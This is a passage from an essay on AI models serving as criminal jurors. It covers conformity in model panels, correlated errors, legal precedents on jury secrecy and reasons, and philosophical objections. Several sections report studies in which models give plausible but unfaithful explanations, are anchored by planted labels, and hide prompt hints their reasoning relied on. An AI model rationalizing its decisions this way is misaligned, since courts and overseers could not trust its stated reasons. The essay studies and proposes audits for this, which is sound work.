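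In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut people's conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. In Soffer and colleagues' study of AI models, an ally with the same group label as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, conformity averaged 21.4 per cent, up from 16.7 per cent with no ally. This increase was smallest when the groups were AI systems and humans, but it is still a bad sign for a jury that depends on its members listening to a lone dissenter.

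The experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that requiring agreement increases conformity. They formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted some copies to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. The copies read a debate about a specific claim and then discussed it. Those in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time and the majority 5 per cent. The unanimity rule for criminal juries would put the same kind of pressure on an AI juror.

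The models did not change their answers mainly in response to the better argument. In the three-copy panels that were free to disagree, minority members who started with the true belief gave up the correct answer 26 per cent of the time, while those who started with the false belief adopted it only 18 per cent of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better: discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, and minority members were more likely to change their answers when they were wrong than when they were right. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so the variety of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

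Models can also change their votes too rarely. Of the 18 juries in *12 Angry AI Agents*, 17 hung. GPT-4o's juries averaged no more than one changed vote per run, even when the prompt told them to be open-minded. The same instruction tripled the number of changes in Llama-4-Scout's juries, from two to six. But each juror was playing a character from the film *12 Angry Men*, usually with an assigned starting vote, which probably partly explains why so few votes changed.

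### Why three models are not three jurors

Jurors who vote without talking cannot put pressure on one another, but a vote improves accuracy only if the jurors make different mistakes. Suppose three jurors are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the jurors always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one juror alone.

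Shared mistakes weaken the protection of unanimity even more. Suppose each of twelve jurors would convict an innocent defendant one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all twelve will convict in only one in a trillion such trials. If the twelve instead judge the decisive point identically in half of all cases, they will all convict in about 5 per cent of such trials (0.5 × 0.1), even though each juror is still wrong only one time in ten.

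Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are newer models from the three families in the North Carolina trial. The models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers in 400 pairs, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

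effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Twelve would count as about 1.7, and no number could count as more than 1.8. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right. In this case the majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than one model. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, it was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less than the models' average of 71 per cent.

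Even unanimous agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, their votes gave about as much information as those of 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 9 per cent of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items that had divided them.

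Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check product data and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for leading models, with a correlation of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 across companies. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved when voting without the other models.

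None of these tasks was a trial, and models might share more or fewer errors when they judge witnesses. A court would have to measure this on cases with known answers, counting both how often individual members of the panel are right and how often the whole panel convicts an innocent defendant.

### Dividing the work between models

A court could also give the models different jobs, as a trial has lawyers for each side and someone else to decide. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. Every procedure used the same written evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and none could search for more.

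In the divided-role hearing, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each propose quotations for or against the claim. A computer program checks that the quotations appear in the evidence. An auditor then reads each one without being told what it is supposed to prove. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, and works out the verdict from the accepted quotations. If it accepts none, the hearing ends in an abstention. In the results below, the same small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, fills every role.

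| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
| --- | --- |
| One judge | 186 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 |
| Tribunal | 164 |
| One judge, replaced by the Tribunal whenever it reaches a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal did worst mainly because it abstained on 132 claims. When it decided, it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the single judge. A criminal court would have to treat an abstention as an acquittal, so abstaining this often would protect some innocent defendants and free many guilty ones. Combining the Tribunal with the single judge worked about as well as five readings and used slightly more computation.

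The auditor largely determined the outcome. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85 to 95 per cent of claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. When a larger Qwen model proposed the quotations, using an auditor from another developer did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of that model's errors. Dividing the roles was therefore much like adding a second judge with many of the same weaknesses as the first.

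Quotations can mislead even after they have been checked. In a version of the experiment without the relevant evidence, the Tribunal judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposers quoted an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365 as evidence against the claim. The quotation was genuine, the auditor accepted it, and the Tribunal ruled the claim false. A larger auditor rejected the same quotation. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning turned off, so stronger ones might avoid such mistakes, but a court should not assume that a verdict with accurate quotations rests on relevant evidence.

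### Human jurors with an AI adviser

If only human jurors vote and AI advises them, the main danger is that they will defer to it. In the Spanish experiment by Agudo and colleagues, some people did so even after committing to their own judgment.

It may be safer to give jurors the best argument for each side. In one part of Carro and colleagues' study, people questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. Among people who instead read a debate between two AI systems, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. The debate group started lower, and its final lead of 9 percentage points over the consultant group could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is consistent with the usual reason for letting both sides speak.

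The largest gains came from combining people's separate judgments. A majority vote among people who had read the debate was right 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent before they read it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the figure to 65 per cent. Discussion after the debate brought no further gain, whether people talked with one another or with two AI systems. The claims were about science and technology, so discussion might be more useful in a trial, where one juror may remember testimony that another missed.

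An adviser could also point jurors to the relevant testimony without offering a conclusion. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers given a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers given no help. Retrieved passages were the safer aid in that experiment.

Recording the jurors' votes before the adviser speaks is worthwhile even if they still defer to the adviser, because doing so shows how much the advice changed their votes. If eight jurors voted to acquit beforehand and all twelve voted to convict afterwards, a judge who saw both sets of ballots would know that the advice might have decided the case. Courts would need an exception to the secrecy of deliberations to allow this, and could perhaps keep the first ballots sealed unless the defendant appeals.

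A stricter design would let the jury reach a unanimous verdict without AI and show jurors the adviser's analysis only if they had voted to convict. They could then reconsider, but an acquittal would be final. Wrong advice could still free a guilty defendant, but it could not turn an acquittal into a conviction. Jurors might also deliberate less carefully if they expected the adviser to catch their mistakes. A court could test for this by telling some mock juries about the adviser in advance and comparing their first verdicts with those of juries that weren't told.

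## Giving reasons that can be checked

Juries in most common-law courts announce a verdict and never explain it. The usual argument for expecting more from an AI juror is that human jurors face other checks. Lawyers question them before the trial, they swear an oath, and each has to defend an opinion to eleven others who may disagree. An oath means little from a system that no court can punish, and copies of one model are poor at catching each other's mistakes because they tend to make the same ones. Those mistakes could also recur in thousands of trials.

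Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think demands for AI to explain its decisions can go too far. They argue that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold AI to an unrealistic standard. People often explain a decision with reasons that had little to do with it. On this view, an AI should explain itself roughly as a person would, in terms of evidence and aims, and should not have to account for its inner workings.

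In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but thinks its hidden processes are riskier. Human thinking is obscure in ways that are stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and could discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill concedes that this difference might disappear if people had spent a long time observing one slowly changing kind of AI. A court could partly meet this condition by keeping the same model for years, but it would still need a way to learn how that model tends to behave.

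### Why deliberations are secret

The case for asking more of an AI is stronger because most of the reasons for letting human jurors keep quiet don't apply to it. When someone challenges a verdict in a US federal court, Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops jurors from testifying about what anyone said during deliberations or what influenced a vote. They may testify only that improper outside information reached the jury, that an outsider improperly influenced a juror, or that the verdict form contains a mistake. The rule encourages frank discussion, protects jurors from harassment by the losing side and makes verdicts final. Only finality justifies keeping an AI jury's deliberations secret, because nobody can harass a language model after the trial and it has no private life to protect.

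The Supreme Court made an exception for racial bias in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), which FindLaw reproduces. After a jury convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of unlawful sexual contact and harassment, two jurors told his lawyer that a third had called him guilty because he was Mexican. The third juror had also dismissed an alibi witness as "an illegal", although the witness had testified that he was a legal resident. None of the jurors had expressed doubt about their impartiality during voir dire. The Court held that the trial court must be able to consider such evidence when a juror clearly states that they relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

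This exception would rarely help a defendant convicted by an AI, because it depends on someone expressing prejudice aloud, and developers train chatbots not to do that. A paired test for bias would be more useful than searching the deliberations for an offensive sentence.

The Court's reasoning is more relevant, because it distinguished misconduct by a single jury "gone off course" from racial bias, which threatened the whole system. The Court had previously refused to hear jurors' evidence of the first kind of misconduct, in a case where some of them were said to be under the influence of alcohol and drugs during the trial. If many courts used the same AI juror, a recurring mistake about alibis or fingerprints would also threaten the whole system.

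### When a defendant must be able to understand the verdict

European human rights law comes closer to requiring an explanation. *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010, available on lagen.nu) concerned Richard Taxquet, whom a Belgian jury had convicted of murdering a former government minister and attempting to murder the minister's partner. He was tried with seven others. The jury answered 32 questions, only four of which concerned him, and answered yes to all four. The questions were worded the same way for every defendant and mentioned no specific facts.

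The European Court of Human Rights held that juries do not have to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Clear directions from the judge, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal can help them understand it. Taxquet had no ordinary appeal, and the questions did not tell him which evidence had persuaded the jury, so the Court found his trial unfair. It contrasted his case with the French trial of Maurice Papon, where the jury's answers to 768 questions had made up for the lack of reasons.

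Six years later, the Court was more lenient about an unexplained jury verdict. *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016, also on lagen.nu) concerned a mother who had killed her five children. Three psychiatrists agreed that a severe mental disturbance had left her unable to control her actions, but the jury found her responsible without explaining why. The Court decided by ten votes to seven that she could still understand the verdict. It relied partly on the sentencing judgment, which mentioned her determination and cold-blooded manner. The professional judges who drafted that judgment had deliberated with the jurors on the sentence but had not attended the deliberations on guilt.

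An explanation can therefore satisfy the Court even if the people who wrote it did not see how the jury decided. In a separate opinion in *Taxquet*, Judge Jebens doubted that reasons written by judges in this way truly reflected the jurors' views. The same doubt applies to an AI juror that reaches a verdict and then writes an explanation.

Spain's system would be a better model for an AI. Spanish juries list the facts they consider proved and not proved, and briefly identify the evidence that persuaded them. A tester could check the specific claims in a list like that.

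### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

An explanation is plausible if it seems to support the verdict. To be faithful, it must meet a harder requirement and report what actually produced the verdict. Suppose an AI juror convicts a man because of a confession the judge has excluded, but its written explanation cites only a shoe print. If the shoe print is strong evidence, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

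Checking that the reasons match the verdict does not solve this problem. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, each simulated juror gave a verdict with brief reasons. The model then checked whether the two were consistent and produced a new decision if they were not. This removes obvious contradictions, but it also guarantees a match whether or not the reasons influenced the verdict.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more useful definition of faithfulness for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The written reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, and it should include everything in the prompt that affected the answer. The model should also use the reasoning, so that changing it changes the answer. The juror in the example doesn't meet this definition because the reasoning leaves out the confession.

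### How planted labels changed verdicts

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studies rationalization in models that judge other models' work. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained their choice. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

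Without changing the texts, the researchers then added labels telling the judge that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older kind of summarizing program.

| Condition | What the judge saw |
| --- | --- |
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The original labels |
| Flip | The labels swapped |
| Placebo | Official-looking labels that carried no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels, then the original ones |

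The study's main anchoring measure compares the verdicts a judge gives with labels to those it gives without them. The score is the share of the total increase across outcomes that went to the outcome the label favored. For example, Gemma-2-9B preferred the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs without labels and in all 1,000 with the original labels. The entire increase went to the outcome the label favored, so the score was 1. The score does not show how large the effect was, because a judge that changed only one verdict to match the label would also score 1.

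The raw counts are more informative. The table shows how often the judge preferred the first summary, out of 1,000 pairs and averaged over the five models. The first summary is the one originally labeled as written by a language model.

| How the judge reached a verdict | Blind | Original labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a verdict and a short explanation | 506 | 922 | 862 |
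| Considered accuracy and other set criteria first | 145 | 786 | 781 |
| Wrote notes with quotations, then scored using only those notes | 54 | 58 | 57 |

Asking the model to work through a list of criteria increased the labels' effect. If a court required an AI juror to discuss each element of the offense, the explanation could be more orderly without reflecting more faithfully how the AI reached its verdict.

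When the labels were swapped, the judges still preferred the same summary, although it now carried the older program's label. The paper's main text describes this as resistance to misleading labels, while its appendix calls it strong anchoring. The safest conclusion is that adding labels changed many verdicts, but not always in the direction the labels suggested.

In another test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with repetition and measured how often judges' explanations echoed this planted cue, for instance by praising the repetition as detail. Between 48 and 70 per cent of explanations did so when judges used set criteria, compared with 15 to 26 per cent when judges had to write notes first.

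Writing notes first therefore looks promising, but these judges also declared a tie in 89 per cent of the blind comparisons. A tie was usually correct because the summaries were so similar. But in a criminal trial, a juror who nearly always found the evidence evenly balanced would be very hard to influence and would almost never convict. A court would need to check that the method still works with strong evidence and with more capable models.

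### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but it is not always an accurate record of how the model decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt and did not mention it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning tends to reflect the model's decision more faithfully when the model needs it to solve the problem, and a long trial might require more such reasoning than a short quiz question.

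The most relevant legal experiment is Sadhu, Arora and Seth's *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026). They required seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, then changed the authority and kept the facts the same. For example, they might ask whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters had violated his right to private life, then whether the staff had violated the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and task. But in one set of human rights cases, changing the authority changed only 31 to 59 per cent of verdicts.

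Those figures do not prove that the other verdicts ignored the law, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither. Contract cases gave a cleaner test, with 12 cases in which the answer should have changed. The models changed their answers in 50 to 67 per cent of them, depending on the model. Twelve cases are too few to rank the models, but they do show that naming the right rule is weak evidence of having applied it.

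Sadhu and colleagues also found that rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts in the human rights cases. Anyone who changes one fact in a case and gets a different verdict therefore has to rule out that rewording alone would have changed it.

A court should not assume that a model that explains its reasoning faithfully on one task will do so on another. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that explains its arithmetic faithfully might still rationalize a verdict.

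### Auditing one verdict

A court can test a verdict's stated reasons without looking inside the model. Suppose an AI juror convicts a man of burglary. Its reasons call a neighbor's identification decisive and say that a shoe print added little. A tester runs the original case 200 times in separate sessions, then does the same with several altered versions. The results might look like this:

| Version of the case | Convictions in 200 runs |
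| --- | --- |
| Original | 176 (88%) |
| Identification reworded, with the same meaning | 168 (84%) |
| Identification removed | 82 (41%) |
| Neighbor says the burglar was someone else | 8 (4%) |
| Shoe print removed | 90 (45%) |

The small drop after rewording could easily be due to chance. Removing the identification more than halved the conviction rate, so it did matter, as the model's stated reasons indicated. But removing the shoe print had almost the same effect, so those reasons were misleading. A defense lawyer who trusted them might have spent the whole appeal challenging the neighbor's eyesight without contesting the shoe print.

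Removing the neighbor's identification tests a juror's stated reasons better than reversing it does. If the neighbor says the burglar was someone else, any competent juror should convict less often, regardless of what persuaded that juror in the original case.

The audit shows that a piece of evidence affected the conviction rate, but not why. The model might cite the neighbor's clear view as its reason for believing her when it actually relied on her job as a police officer. To find out, the tester would have to change her job while keeping her view of the burglar the same. The audit also cannot detect an influence that the reasons never mention, such as the defendant's dialect, unless someone thinks to test for it.

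An unchanged verdict does not prove that the reasons were false. If the police have both the man's fingerprints and his confession, either might be enough to convict. Removing them one at a time would then change nothing, although both supported the verdict, so the tester should also remove them together. Sadhu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". This changed at most 22 per cent of answers, but the surrounding text may have made the name unnecessary.

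An audit also tests how the model usually decides, but the defendant is appealing one particular verdict. If the model gives different reasons for convicting in the other runs, the official explanation may be only one of several it could have produced. The tester should count in how many of the 176 convictions the model called the identification decisive.

Some developers already build such checks into their systems. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that sorts reports of possible money laundering. The tool scored 0.76 for updating its explanation properly when a critical piece of evidence was removed, compared with 0.57 for a version that retrieved evidence but did not run these checks. That is a useful improvement, but it leaves a lot of room for unfaithful explanations.

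Developers could also train models to pass the audit. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of their own behavior match what they do. If a model convicts people partly because of their dialect, developers could train its descriptions to fit its behavior, which would reveal the prejudice, or train its behavior to fit its descriptions, which might remove the prejudice, but only if the descriptions were fair to begin with.

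### What to record and who may see it

None of this is possible unless the court keeps a record of the exact model version and settings, the complete prompt (including any hidden instructions), the transcript and exhibits as the model received them, and the full output. The developer would have to keep that version available until the last appeal ended, which could take years. An open model would make this easier, because the court could store its own copy.

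The record should include every run. Otherwise, an official could keep rerunning the case until the model produced a guilty verdict, then discard the earlier runs. The court should decide before the trial how many times to run the case and how the results will determine the verdict. If the reasons later fail an audit, simply asking the model for better ones would hide the problem.

Both sides need equal access to these records and enough computing time to test them. An independent expert should be able to run the model too, under a confidentiality order if the developer has trade secrets to protect. The public could see a version of the records without private details about victims and witnesses.

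Access before the verdict is a harder problem. The parties need some access to screen the model for bias, but a rich litigant with unlimited access could rehearse thousands of closing arguments on the juror that will decide the case. Giving both sides the same limited number of runs, on cases other than their own, would reduce this advantage.

American courts might also have to change Rule 606(b). It bars evidence of "a juror's statement" about deliberations, so if the law treated an AI as a juror, a judge could read it to exclude the model's written reasoning. On a mixed jury, the court would have to separate the AI's output from anything that revealed what the human jurors had said.

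Appeal courts would also need limits. A defendant who tested a hundred irrelevant details would probably find a few that, by chance, seemed to matter. The court could require each side to name the facts it wants to test before seeing any results, and could order a new trial only if the effect was large. A different verdict from a newer model should not be enough for a new trial, because then no conviction would ever be final.

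Within those limits, an appeal could answer some questions about an AI's verdict that it could not answer about a human jury's. Taxquet also complained that he had never been able to question an anonymous witness. Because the jury had given no reasons, the European Court could not tell whether his conviction depended on what that witness had said. If an AI had decided the case, an appeal court could have found out by rerunning the AI without the witness's information. If the conviction rate stayed the same, the judges would still have to decide whether the remaining evidence was strong enough to convict him.

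## Whether jury service should be reserved for humans

Some writers would keep an AI off the jury even if years of testing showed that it convicted fewer innocent people than human juries do, treated defendants alike and gave the real reasons for its conclusions. They object to what an AI is, or to its place in society.

UNC School of Law reports that Joseph Kennedy built the North Carolina mock trial around four values of criminal justice: accuracy, freedom from bias, efficiency and legitimacy. Tests mostly provide evidence about the first three, but the arguments for human-only juries are mainly about legitimacy, which concerns who has the right to decide.

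### Jurors who could stand trial themselves

A juror who convicts a neighbor of burglary could one day face the same charge and be judged by a neighbor herself. The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility and argue that a democracy should insist on it. They would accept robot jurors once there are robot defendants. Role-reversibility gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality. It also makes a verdict a form of self-rule, because the people who apply the law have to live under it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility explains some of the jury trial's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping jury trials, though they don't claim that jury trials began for this reason.

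The legal site Jotwell's review of their article adds that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automated judgments of guilt, and that these systems also place the authorities above the people being judged.

Some human jurors fit the principle of role-reversibility badly. During the Vietnam War, American women could sit on federal juries that tried men for refusing the draft, although only men could be drafted. A juror with a few months to live would never serve a long sentence. Few people would call either juror's vote illegitimate, so role-reversibility cannot require that jurors be at risk of the same charge or punishment. It could instead require only that jurors be subject to the criminal law in general. But a retired banker is subject to the drug laws in the same sense as a teenager who sells drugs on a street corner, and he has much less reason to think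 he could be in the teenager's place. This weaker requirement therefore depends on jurors' equal legal standing rather than on any real fear of changing places.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies most directly in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. A democracy may need it when humans judge, but could perhaps achieve the same ends another way when AI does. One such end might be to stop officials from imposing harsh rules they will never have to obey. A model has no career or property to protect, so exempting it from the law is less dangerous than exempting an official. The company or government that controls the model does have interests, but the people who run it can still be defendants. A court could require them to face the same model as everyone else, but it would first have to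 check that the model did not favor its makers.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez and makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate". It explains that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Automating undeserved leniency would not be enough, since hardly anyone would call a program merciful for acquitting one guilty defendant in fifty at random.

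Mercy is a better reason to keep humans somewhere in the legal system than to keep them on the jury. Most American jurors decide guilt and not punishment, so they can show mercy mainly through jury nullification. Judges could still choose lighter sentences, and governors could still grant pardons, after an AI had found the facts. People also show mercy unevenly, so an unsympathetic defendant might prefer a juror who shows none to anyone. In Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal, the judges were much more willing to depart from an unfavorable ruling for the sympathetic defendant than for the unsympathetic one.

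### A verdict that should trouble someone

In the film *Mercy* (2026), a man accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent, or an AI judge will execute him. In the 2026 essay *AI is showing up in court cases*, the jury scholar Chakravarti argues that such a score misrepresents what a verdict is. A conviction seriously harms a person, and jurors should feel the gravity of perhaps doing that to someone innocent. By convicting, they also show they are willing to answer for the punishment. If an AI convicted the same person on the same evidence, nobody would have felt that gravity or taken responsibility for the punishment.

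Chakravarti distinguishes the quality of a doubt from its quantity. Suppose two jurors are each 90 per cent sure that a man committed a burglary. One hesitates because the street was dark when a neighbor saw him. The other can't understand why the man would break a window when he had a key. The second doubt gives the jury something to discuss, and it could disappear or become a reason to acquit. A juror who knew only the percentage would not know whether to keep deliberating.

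The essay draws on the legal scholar James Whitman's history of reasonable doubt. Medieval Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they believed those tasks belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had adopted the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", which acknowledged this hesitation and let jurors convict without claiming to know everything. Whitman suggests that requiring unanimity also gave jurors "moral comfort", since twelve people could share responsibility.

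This history gives critics of the argument some support. If unanimity comforts jurors by dividing the responsibility among twelve people, it reduces the burden that Chakravarti wants them to feel. A troubled juror is also not necessarily a careful one, because distress about the victim can push a juror towards convicting the only suspect available. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists emotional discipline, meaning the ability to set aside personal sympathies and dislikes, among the qualities people want in a judge.

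An AI juror could probably distinguish between kinds of doubt. A court could require it to say what each doubt is about and what would resolve it. A tester could then add evidence that the man had lost his key, which should remove the doubt about the window but leave the one about the dark street. The training that teaches a language model to predict text heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which counts against Chakravarti's claim that AI systems are trained to maximize predictive certainty.

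The claim that someone ought to feel the weight of convicting a person is about what a society owes the people it punishes. It could be true even if jurors who did not feel that weight made fewer mistakes, so no test of verdicts can settle it.

### Citizens as a check on the state

In *Revisiting Suggested Jury Reforms*, the constitutional scholar Amar (2025) compares jury service to voting. He also compares jurors to legislators, because they make moral judgments about what is reasonable and who deserves punishment. In his analogy, the jury is the lower house of a two-chamber judiciary. Amar does not discuss AI, but his comparison with voting suggests why even a perfect simulation of a jury would not be enough, just as a program that could predict an election's result would not be a reason to cancel the election.

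Amar thinks no individual juror is impartial, and that an impartial jury comes from letting all kinds of people serve, much as an accurate poll comes from a representative sample. He imagines a suburban juror who believes a police officer's testimony because the officers he has met were honest. Another juror laughs and says the police always lie, and the two start discussing how their neighborhoods differ. At the panel after the North Carolina mock trial, the law professor Eisha Jain likewise argued that jurors bring life experience that AI cannot replicate. She called the idea of an AI jury "absolutely dystopian" and disputed that cleaner legal reasoning means better justice. She also valued jurors' power to refuse to convict, and doubted that an AI would ever ask why a case was a criminal case at all.

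A tester could examine part of Jain's doubt by giving models minor cases, such as a scuffle between children, and counting how often they question the prosecution unprompted. But a human juror who questions the prosecution can also act on their conclusion with some democratic authority. A good test score would not give a model that authority, and it is hard to see who could. A private developer answers to its owners and customers, not to the people of the district. If the government built the model, it would control both the prosecutor and the juror who is supposed to check the prosecutor.

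Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), rejects the related claim that judges must belong to the community they judge, citing colonial judges as a counterexample. Colonial judges show that outsiders are able to judge, but they are poor evidence that people should accept outsiders' judgments. The American Declaration of Independence listed the loss of jury trials among the colonists' complaints against the king.

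A more serious objection is that the defendant bears the consequences of other people's participation. Amar follows the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville in describing jury service as a free public school, and says that it is "less about the parties and more about the jurors". Someone facing twenty years in prison could fairly object to their trial being used to educate jurors. Civic education may justify asking people to give up a week of work, but it is a poor reason to accept more wrongful convictions. The jury's role as a check on the state is a better reason, because it also protects defendants.

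### Whether a model understands what it decides

Matthew Kotzen, who chairs UNC's philosophy department, raised a different problem at the panel. A system has to represent the world to apply the standard of reasonable doubt, and Kotzen considers it "dramatically unsettled" whether predicting the next word amounts to belief or understanding. A juror who doubts that the neighbor saw the burglar has a belief about the street and the neighbor's eyesight, while a model that expresses the same doubt may only be producing the sort of sentence that tends to follow such testimony.

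The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment is a stronger version of this worry, and *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) applies it to law. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with an English rulebook for choosing which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones he receives. His answers convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he understands none of the symbols. Searle concludes that a computer following rules for symbols does not understand them either.

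Tests can help with Kotzen's doubt. If a parked van blocked a witness's view, moving the van across the street in the description of the scene should restore the view, and a model that keeps track of the scene should then give the testimony more weight. A model that passed hundreds of varied tests like this would very probably represent the scene in some way. The tests would not answer Searle's objection, because the man in his Chinese room also gives perfect answers without understanding them. But if perfect answers are no evidence of understanding, it is fair to ask why a defendant should care about understanding for its own sake.

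Afrouzi argues that how a machine decides matters, regardless of whether it understands. He grants that its rulings might match a good human judge's word for word. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every ruling from patterns in earlier texts, and a Martian that predicts it from the movements of physical particles. Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why he *ought* to pay. The monster can truthfully say only that certain patterns of words go with such an order, which does not answer his question. The monster could replace an economist, because a market forecast does not need to answer that kind of question, but a court order does. Attaching a persuasive legal argument to the order would not help, because the argument was not the basis of the decision. Afrouzi thinks that all data-driven AI is in the monster's position, however accurate it becomes,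 because it works by correlation.

Humans can easily meet this standard. Even a tyrant who decided on a whim would meet it, and so does a judge who applies a rule mechanically, since "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question.

It is less clear that every AI system fails the standard. Afrouzi says such systems only predict what humans would decide or regard as correct. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, GPT-5 followed the stated law far more reliably than the judges, so it was not simply predicting what judges do. Afrouzi could reply that it was still predicting which answer people would call correct, but he would then need to explain what a judge who applies the rule mechanically does that the model does not. He says his argument does not assume machines are unconscious, yet he places justification "at the level of conscious human reasoning" when he explains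 why the physical processes in a judge's brain do not raise the same problem.

Juries are an even greater difficulty, as Afrouzi admits. Jurors keep their reasons secret and may each have a different one, so a jury's verdict seems to lack a rationale too. He calls this objection powerful and outlines several replies without fully defending them. One is that jurors decide facts, as the economist does, and a finding of fact needs no moral or legal justification. This reply would allow human juries, but it would also allow AI jurors. It works better for whether a traffic light was green than for whether a driver was careless, which is partly a moral question. Another reply is that each juror has a proper reason even if nobody else hears it. If no reply succeeds, Afrouzi would limit his argument to trials without a jury.

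Avery describes a simpler complaint, which draws on the law professor Frank Pasquale's work. A woman who goes to court to contest a fine is promised that a person will listen to her, respond to what she said and take responsibility for the answer. A machine could apply the rules perfectly and that promise would still be broken. Human jurors keep only part of it, since they listen to the defendant but never explain how they took his arguments into account.

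### What a human-only rule could cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human juries convict 50 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, and that an AI jury would convict 20 without freeing more of the guilty. Reserving jury service for humans would then lead to 30 more wrongful convictions. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept this kind of harm, saying that their argument applies even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". They value having jurors who could also stand trial one day, but that may not be much comfort to someone wrongly convicted of murder.

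The firearms and wiretap experiments showed that human jurors make mistakes that matter, so the case against an AI jury should not rest on the assumption that human jurors are reliable. Models have also made serious errors, and no experiment has yet shown that one would do better than human jurors across a whole trial, which is the evidence needed to justify an AI jury.

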